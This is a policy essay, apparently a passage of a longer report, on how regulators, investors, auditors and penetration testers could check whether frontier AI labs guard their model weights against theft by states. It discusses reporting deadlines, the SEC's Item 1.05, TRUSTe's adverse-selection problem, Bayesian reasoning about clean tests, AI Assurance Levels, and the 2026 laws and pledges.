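In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Its list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, but the first item, "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights", does not require death or injury. A lab would have to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it, or of learning facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The agency would share the report with other parts of the federal government and with national laboratories, but the public could not obtain it under public-records laws.

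Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, though it acknowledged that the bill wasn't perfect. Anthropic's own definition would close the law's most important gap, because a theft by a state would count on the day the lab discovered it. But the definition is narrower than California's in one respect, since it covers only copying and malicious alteration. If someone is hurt, SB 53 covers both unauthorised access to weights and copying.

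This would spare labs from reporting the engineer who opened a file too early, but it could also let real intrusions go unreported. Suppose an intruder spends a week on a server that holds weights, and the logs don't show whether any data left. The lab would have to report the intrusion only if it reasonably believed that the intruder had copied the weights. A lab with poor logs could more easily decide that it had no grounds for that belief, so the labs that monitor their systems worst might have to report the least.

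Anthropic has an interest in the proposal because it is a likely target of such thefts. A confidential report would harm it much less than a public announcement, and its large rivals would have to follow the same rule. These motives may explain why the proposal would keep customers and investors uninformed, though they don't make the definition a bad one.

### What a listed lab must tell investors

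Publicly traded American companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular accounts. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, which requires a company to describe the nature, scope and timing of any material cyber incident and its likely effect on the business. This includes incidents on systems the company uses but doesn't own, so it would cover a theft from a rented data centre.

The company has four business days to report the incident, starting when it decides the incident is material rather than when the theft happens or is discovered. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

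The theft of Anthropic's best model would very likely qualify. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a fall of even 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion. But a company's lawyers might decide otherwise if the stolen model was an older one, or if the thief was an intelligence service that seemed likely to keep the weights to itself and take no customers from the lab.

The test also depends on the company's size and other business. Model weights might make up most of Anthropic's value but only a small part of Alphabet's, which also owns a search engine and YouTube, so the same theft could be material for Anthropic but not for Alphabet. The harm a stolen model might do to others matters only so far as it affects shareholders, for instance through lawsuits. In the earlier example, where a theft threatened others with $3 billion of harm and the lab with $0.4 billion, investors would care mainly about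 the $0.4 billion.

The US Attorney General can delay an announcement if they decide it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30, and then by 60 more in extraordinary cases involving national security. Any further delay needs an order from the SEC. The government might want a delay after a theft by a state, perhaps to watch what the thief does next.

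AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. It did not announce the theft until July 12, twelve weeks later, after the Justice Department had approved two delays.

The table follows an imaginary lab that is listed in the United States and has signed the European code. The lab confirms on Monday, February 1, 2027, that a state has copied its weights, and decides on Friday, February 5, that the theft is material.

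| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 6 | Deadline for the first report to the AI Office |
| February 11 | Deadline for the public announcement on Form 8-K |
| February 16 | Deadline for a report to a federal agency, if Anthropic's proposal were law |
| June 11 | Latest date for the announcement if the Attorney General orders every available delay |

California and New York don't appear because neither would require a report.

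Item 1.05 now covers most of the leading American labs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which, like Meta, has long been listed. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration effective and that it expected its shares to start trading on Nasdaq the next day. The offering of 980 million shares at $83 each was worth $81 billion (Krudy, 2026).

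OpenAI remains the main exception. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI may explore a listing as early as 2027. Companies can begin the process by submitting a confidential draft, as Anthropic did in June, although Anthropic chose to announce its submission. Until OpenAI sells shares to the public, a theft of its weights would not trigger Item 1.05, even if the theft mattered to the company's private investors.

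### What Anthropic's prospectus told investors

Before selling shares, a company has to publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic's became public on October 26, 2026, as part of a registration document called an S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned that hackers could obtain confidential information about its models, and named states and state-sponsored groups as possible attackers. Anthropic also warned that someone might get a job at the company under a false identity, and that outsiders might pressure employees into handing over sensitive data.

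These dangers are all realistic, and the warning about false identities matches what state actors have done elsewhere. But a lab at SL5 could publish the same warnings as a lab at SL2, since both could lose their weights to a sufficiently determined state. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and secure companies want that protection as much as insecure ones. thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, calls such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though with parts that matter.

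The warnings CBS News describes contain none of the facts that would help an investor compare two labs, such as the results of staged attacks. Anthropic's risk reports, which anyone can read for free, contain more information about its defences.

A company that presents a known event as a mere possibility can be guilty of misleading investors. In 2024, Unisys paid $4 million to settle an SEC case of this kind. According to the SEC, Unisys had described cyberattacks as hypothetical risks although it knew that hackers had broken into its systems twice and taken gigabytes of data. Anthropic's prospectus warns only that hackers "could" gain access, which would have been legally risky if Anthropic had known of a theft of its weights. The warning is therefore some evidence that Anthropic knew of no such theft in October 2026, though it could have missed one.

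Now that Anthropic is listed, it will also have to describe in each annual report how it manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them. Investors will learn who is responsible for security, but companies with very different defences can give similar descriptions of their committees and procedures.

### When a regulator can ask

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to request information from developers of general-purpose models, demand access to their models and order recalls. It could ask a lab directly whether anyone had gained unauthorised access to its weights in the past two years, without waiting for the lab to decide that an incident is reportable. A lab that had not reported a theft because of the code's ambiguous wording would then have to disclose it or lie.

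Lying to the Commission is much riskier than breaking California's reporting rule. Under the AI Act, incorrect or misleading answers can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. The maximum for Anthropic would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, or just over $1 billion based on its revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026.

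The Commission can also ask about defences, which may be more useful than asking about thefts. It could request the list of people with access to the weights, or the share of staged thefts that the lab's monitors caught. The code requires labs to keep some of these records ready. Its list of required documents includes a detailed description of a model's safety measures, but it covers security only through a general reference to "processes, measures, and key decisions" for reducing risk.

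The answers are confidential, so customers would still not see them. Customers could benefit indirectly if the Commission forced a lab to improve weak defences, but the Commission would have to recognise the weakness from the lab's own description. People who can do this are expensive to hire, and labs and intelligence services compete for them.

Anthropic's proposal would give an American agency similar powers. Labs would supply detailed documentation of their security on request and regularly pay for test attacks on their own systems. They would then tell the agency what kinds of weakness the tests found and how much progress they had made on fixes. If five labs reported, the agency could at least see which ones kept reporting the same unfixed weakness.

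### No deadline starts before the lab knows

All of these deadlines depend on what a lab has noticed. California's starts when the lab discovers an incident, and Europe's when it becomes aware of one. New York's starts when the lab reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The lab therefore can't wait until it is certain before reporting, but it won't form that belief if it never examines its logs.

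It is also somewhat unclear whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's leaders, for example, didn't know about the warning that one of its teams had seen in May 2026. If an engineer saw signs of a theft and told only her own team, the lab could argue that it had not yet become aware.

The European code goes furthest in requiring labs to look for serious incidents. Its signatories have to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of them, and make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them. These measures might reveal a theft if the thief offered the model to the public, but not if an intelligence service kept it to itself.

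The length of the reporting deadline hardly matters when a lab is slow to notice a theft. If a lab takes six months to discover a theft, a 72-hour deadline means it must report within about 186 days of the theft, and a 15-day deadline means within about 198. Detecting the theft in three months instead of six would save about 90 days, more than seven times the 12 days saved by the shorter deadline.

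Many thefts may never be noticed. Suppose, as before, that labs detect 20% of thefts by states. If states stole weights 1,000 times and nobody was hurt, labs would report none of the thefts under California's law, and up to 200 under Anthropic's definition if every lab obeyed it. The 800 undetected thefts would go unreported under every rule in the first table, whatever the deadline or fine.

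## Audits, certificates and tests by outsiders

A lab's customers can rely on someone they trust to inspect its defences for them. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information examines the lab and states a conclusion. A used-car buyer solves a similar problem by paying a mechanic to inspect the car.

An outside examination of a lab's security is worth trusting only if it meets three conditions. The examiner needs access to what the lab keeps private, such as its logs and the list of people who can reach the weights, and the freedom to look for copies of the weights that the lab forgot to mention. The examiner also needs to be about as skilled as the attacker, because someone who knows only how criminals work can judge only whether a lab is protected against criminals. Finally, the examiner must be independent, so that they are not penalized for reporting bad news.

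It is hard for an assessor to have access, independence and relevant expertise all at once. A lab's own security team isn't independent, a journalist has no access, and an accounting firm may have both independence and access but know little about how an intelligence service steals files.

Business customers usually ask for certificates such as a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm checks whether the controls a company has described exist and work. The company largely decides which systems the report covers, and the accountants don't attack those systems the way a state would.

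### Website seals that pointed the wrong way

A certificate can mislead people if untrustworthy firms are more likely to seek it. In the 2000s, websites could pay organisations such as TRUSTe for a seal meant to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the seals with how the sites behaved.

Edelman took his evidence from SiteAdvisor and disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited websites, gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail sent there. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman then matched the results for about half a million popular sites against the certifiers' membership lists.

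| Seal | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have lowered a visitor's trust in the site. The pattern held when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail in more ways.

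TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One member made advertising software that was known for installing itself without consent and could be disguised as a printer driver.

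BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in more detail, and its members did better. There were only three bad sites, however, so the difference could be chance. Its strictness also kept the programme small. It had issued 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

TRUSTe (2006), replying to an early version of the study, called its process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. The 12% shows that TRUSTe turned some sites away, but not that it turned away the right ones. A better defence was that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while the seal mostly concerned privacy policies. A site could keep to its stated policy and still flood its users with email. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

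The seal also became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour. The founders were reputable companies that hoped to avoid regulation, and later members benefited from the reputation the founders had given the seal. Something similar could happen with AI labs. If the best-defended lab volunteers for a new security certificate, customers will learn to respect it, and a weaker lab will have a reason to get one as cheaply as it can.

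### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A seller who picks and pays the evaluator can look for an easy one. This happened under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Ross Anderson described the problem in the 2001 article that applied Akerlof's lemons to computer security. Under an older American scheme, the government paid for evaluations. A European scheme made the vendor pay a licensed commercial laboratory instead. The Common Criteria kept that arrangement, so vendors could shop for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest.

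Letting vendors try several laboratories can make certificates much less reliable, even if no laboratory lowers its standards. In an example with invented figures, half of all products are weak, strong products always pass, and any one laboratory passes a weak product 20% of the time. If vendors must use the laboratory they are assigned, a certified product has an 83% chance of being strong. If a vendor can try up to five laboratories and advertise the first pass, 67% of weak products end up with a certificate, and a certified product has only a 60% chance of being strong, though customers see the same certificate in both cases.

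Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can also write the document that states what its product should withstand. The vendor can therefore pass by claiming that the product withstands very little, which matters for the Illinois law described below.

AI labs, too, could shop for favourable auditors. Their auditors would be under more pressure than most, because there are so few frontier labs that losing one client could ruin a specialist firm. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend standard contracts that prevent such shopping, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a lab and an audit firm. For the most demanding audits, they want someone other than the lab to pay.

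### What a clean test shows

Labs also hire professionals to attack their systems. A report that the attackers failed is stronger evidence of security the more skilled those attackers were.

Suppose a lab is 90% likely to have a hole that a state would find, and each test by outsiders has a 20% chance of finding such a hole. Out of 1,000 labs like this, 900 have a hole. Four independent tests would all miss it at 41% of those, or about 369 labs. The other 100 labs have no hole and pass every time. So 469 labs have four clean reports, and 369 of them, or 79%, still have a hole.

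If *p* is the starting estimate that a hole exists, *d* is the chance that one test finds the hole and *n* is the number of clean tests, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]. The table keeps *p* at 90%.

| Chance that one test finds the hole | After one clean test | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| 60% | 78% | 59% | 19% |
| 90% | 47% | 8% | 0.1% |

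One clean test by the 60% team provides about as much evidence as four by the 20% team. The 20% team would need ten clean tests to bring the estimate down to about half.

The starting figure is invented, but a high one is reasonable because Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer is secure against states with previously unknown attack methods.

Even 79% may be too optimistic, because it assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the hole. Commercial testers train on the same published techniques and tend to miss the same holes. Suppose that half of the holes depend on methods only a state knows, so commercial testers never find them, and that each test finds 40% of the rest. A single test still finds 20% of all holes, but four clean tests lower the estimate only to 84%, and no number of clean tests could bring it below 82%.

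Tests that find a weakness are more useful to the lab than tests that find nothing, because the lab can fix the weakness. They also show that the testers can find one. The METR staff member who found several weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks probably did more for its security than a clean report would have. But customers who hear only about clean tests can't tell whether the lab is secure or the testers weren't good enough to find its weaknesses.

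### Better testers and other kinds of evidence

A hired team can't do as much work as a state can. Five testers working for a month put in five person-months, while RAND's upper figure for an SL4-type operation is 100 specialists for a year, or 1,200 person-months. The lab can partly make up for this by giving its testers things a state would eventually obtain for itself, such as design documents, an ordinary employee's account or a machine inside the network. The testers can then spend their month on the defences closest to the weights.

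The lab can also measure how well its testers find weaknesses by planting some without telling them. If they find only two of ten, they probably miss most weaknesses of that kind. This works only for the kinds of weakness that someone at the lab thought to plant.

*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, shows demand for better testing. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier security tests matched to the attackers they imitate second for cost-effectiveness, and methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits to labs and could profit from the recommendations, so RAND sent it to independent reviewers. The recommendations seem sensible regardless of who profits, but the rankings are the opinions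 of a small group.

In a **design review**, reviewers study how the lab has built its systems and work out which attacks the design rules out. For example, if hardware caps the speed of the only connection out of a secure facility, no software flaw will let an intruder send the weights out quickly by that route. A test, by contrast, can show only that one team failed to break in on one occasion. NCC Group's examination of Amazon's Nitro servers, which came up in the dispute over Anthropic's policy, was a design review.

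But a reviewer may approve a good design while a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a machine that doesn't follow it, so the lab also needs someone to check that its real systems match the plans. If a review that would have revealed the hole 70% of the time also finds nothing, the estimated chance that the hole exists falls from 79% in the first example to about 53%, provided the review doesn't share the testers' blind spots.

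Government teams could help most with flaws that commercial testers miss, because intelligence services know attack methods that aren't public. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified threat information with the labs. But an agency may hesitate to use its best methods in a test. The lab will fix the flaw, and the supplier of the faulty software may also fix it, in which case the agency would lose a way into its own targets. Customers abroad may also doubt an American agency's word about an American lab.

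Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models before release. The tests mostly measure what a model can do, so a good result is little evidence that the lab guards the model's weights well.

### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues contains the most detailed plan for auditing labs. It proposes that private auditors verify a lab's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Governments would set the rules and supervise the auditors. The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

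| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Versions of one model through its public interface, and a limited set of internal documents | Any gap between the documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in whatever they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
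| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including physical sites at short notice, with tamper-evident logs and several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of |

The paper describes its cost figures as loose guesses. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if enough money went into developing them. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

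The plan explicitly covers the theft of weights under information security, one of its four categories of risk. Brundage and colleagues also explain how an audit can be accurate and still mislead. A lab may protect its public service well while leaving its weight storage or training systems comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the service would give a good report, but a thief who took the weights from an exposed system could use them without any of the service's safeguards. An auditor could also approve the lab's best-known model and miss a customised version in a customer's data centre. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

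The checks would depend on the level. At AAL-2, auditors should catch basic failures of security controls. At AAL-3, they would directly verify every important part of the lab's security. AAL-4 adds rewards for employees who report a theft. The paper suggests a thorough security review once or twice a year, with continuous automated checks on things that change faster.

An AAL measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, while RAND's security levels rank defences by the attacker they stop, so an AAL-3 audit could establish very convincingly that a lab is only at SL2. AALs rise mainly with the auditors' ability to catch a lab that misleads them. This deals well with access and independence but does less for the third condition, skill to match the attacker, because an honest lab and an honest auditor can both overlook a flaw that a state knows about. According to the paper, flaws unknown to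 the whole industry may remain even at AAL-3, for example in widely used open-source software. A customer would need to know both the AAL and which attackers the auditors had considered.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the running example, a lab with sceptical customers gains $30 million a year by moving to SL4 and proving that it has. An audit costing several million dollars a year would leave most of that gain. It would also be a costly signal, since a lab still at SL3 would expect to fail.

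Qualified auditors are harder to find, and labs may not want to let them in. According to the paper, most outside evaluators had no more access than the public at the end of 2025, and they paid comparatively little attention to how the companies were run. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but that review was about how a model might behave. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR and UL Solutions, so they too have an interest in seeing audits spread.

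### Making SL5 checkable

An auditor can't confirm that a lab is at SL5 until people agree on what SL5 requires in practice. RAND defines SL5 by the attackers a lab should be able to stop, and an auditor can't test that directly because it would mean hiring 1,000 specialists for several years. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues is an attempt to specify the requirements, which would give auditors something more definite to check.

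Under the standard, auditors check whether a lab's defences match a list of requirements, because nobody can determine whether those defences would hold. A lab that met every requirement might still be breached by a state that had found a way around them. How much an audit reveals about a lab's security therefore depends on the list, so people with state-level skills need to test the standard before anyone relies on it.

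Hardware could make the auditor's job easier. The experts behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked three relevant projects among their ten most important:

- confidential computing, in which the processor keeps weights and other data in a protected area while it uses them (fourth)
- a tamper-resistant module designed specifically to hold weights (eighth)
- formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system can't do certain things, such as let data out without authorisation (ninth)

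All three would shift some of the auditor's attention from people to machines. An auditor could check that the module enforces a rule about copying weights, and that the lab hasn't swapped the module for another, instead of asking whether hundreds of employees follow the rule. Some chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running, which an outsider can verify remotely.

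A proof holds only under its assumptions. The signed statement could be false if the chip's maker made a mistake, or if a spy altered the chip on its way to the data centre. A module also cannot protect a copy of the weights that someone made before the lab installed it.

### Laws and pledges by late 2026

Governments and labs took several steps towards outside checks in 2026, but none requires anyone to find out whether a lab could stop a state from stealing its weights.

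| Measure | Status | Does it cover the theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit duty | Binding from January 1, 2028 | Partly: the auditor checks whether the lab follows its own published practices |
| California's verification framework and auditor registry | Law, signed in September 2026 | Not specifically: it governs the people who assess AI |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on September 29, 2026 | Not by name |
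| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Unclear |

#### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company that fails to arrange an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

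The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against transfer by insiders or outsiders. Every year an auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied. ("Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use but not download. The Act doesn't define the word, and a lab could argue that it means only models that haven't come out yet.)

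The Act gives the auditor good access, covering all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. Every large developer needs an audit, so the scheme can't disproportionately attract the worst ones, as TRUSTe did, and the best ones can't claim credit just for taking part.

The Act only partly protects the auditor's independence. The lab and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. But the lab still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient.

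The Act is weakest on auditors' skill. It calls for experience with people who have technical expertise in the "safety" of frontier models, but doesn't mention expertise in how states break into networks. It also sets no minimum level of security. A lab that promises SL2 and delivers it would pass, just as a vendor could pass under the Common Criteria by claiming little. Any auditor would find it hard to show a breach of xAI's old promise of "appropriate information security standards." But labs must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so a widely accepted standard for weight security could lead them to promise more.

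A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system (DLA Piper, July 2026). Licensing could remove the most careless auditors, but labs could still look for the most lenient of the rest.

#### California

California passed two laws on AI assessors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that an earlier version of the bill applied its minimum standards to audits under any state statute. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version, which banned conflicts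 of interest and provided for reports of misconduct.

A registry would have made it easier to expose a certifier like TRUSTe. But registering auditors doesn't require a lab to hire one, and the descriptions of the two laws don't mention tests of how well labs protect their weights. SB 53 has no audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

#### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House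 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord describes those controls as ways to monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking into other systems. It doesn't list protecting the model from theft. A lab could ask its auditor to examine that too, but its promise doesn't require it.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, so this may change. For now each signatory can choose its own evaluator and questions, the same freedom that weakened the Common Criteria. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days,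 which would be around early February 2027.

#### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Someone working inside a lab every day could notice things an annual audit would miss, such as an exception to a security rule that never gets closed. But Amodei proposed the evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, and it's unclear whether they would look at how a lab guards its weights. Their usefulness would also depend on whether they could publish criticism the lab disliked, and whether they would start to think like employees if they stayed for a long time.

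### Can a lab prove its security without helping thieves?

Labs have a serious objection to disclosure, because describing their defences would help attackers. A state that read a full audit report would learn which logs nobody checks, which exceptions remain open and who can approve a transfer. It could skip months of reconnaissance and avoid the mistakes most likely to expose it. This would harm the third parties whom better security is supposed to protect.

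Some security details are more dangerous to disclose than others. A good design should still work when the attacker knows about it. Anthropic said publicly in 2025 that two people must approve access to its weights, and Amazon has published the principles of its Nitro design. Apparently neither company thought it had given much away. A list of current weaknesses, however, is useful to a thief until the lab fixes them.

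The usual answer is to let an auditor see everything and publish only the conclusion. Investors rely on financial audits without reading the company's contracts, and companies considering a merger let selected people study confidential files in isolated "clean rooms". Brundage and colleagues suggest similar methods for AI, such as having auditors work on the lab's premises or on devices that the lab monitors, and dividing the work so that no single auditor learns all the details. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the lab's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

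In Illinois, a lab can make the auditor read documents on site and forbid notes and copies. It can also redact the published report to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. If the auditor's working papers reach the state, they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

This answers most of the objection but leaves three difficulties.

Auditing labs makes the auditor a target. A firm that audits five labs and keeps notes on their weaknesses would be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than any one of its clients, and probably easier to break into. Keeping the notes at the labs reduces this danger but makes the audit harder to do well, because auditors can't easily compare labs or check one another's work from memory.

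Publishing even an audit's bare conclusion gives attackers some information. If auditors announced that one lab was at SL4 and another at SL2, a state would know which to attack first. But a capable state can learn much of this by probing both labs, which customers can't do, so secrecy about the overall level probably hurts customers more than it hurts spies. The auditor could also give a weak lab a few months to improve before publishing. People would then rightly be suspicious of a lab with no published result.

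The third difficulty is that labs can redact what is embarrassing as well as what is secret. In Illinois, the lab decides what to redact and writes the public summary. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and it must not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. But the Act entitles the state only to a redacted version, so an official who suspects that a lab has cut too much may have trouble checking. The risk report Anthropic published in August left out the caveats on six of its ten controls, and readers couldn't judge whether those caveats were minor. It would be safer for the auditor to write the summary, or at least to certify that it gives the same impression as the full version.

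A published conclusion also needs enough detail for readers to judge it. "The auditors found no significant problems" could describe a weak test or a strong one. An auditor could instead report that eight former intelligence officers, with full access to the designs and an ordinary employee's account, spent six months trying to copy the weights from every site that held them and failed. Those details would barely help a thief, but they would let a customer make a reasonable guess at how likely the test was to find a weakness.
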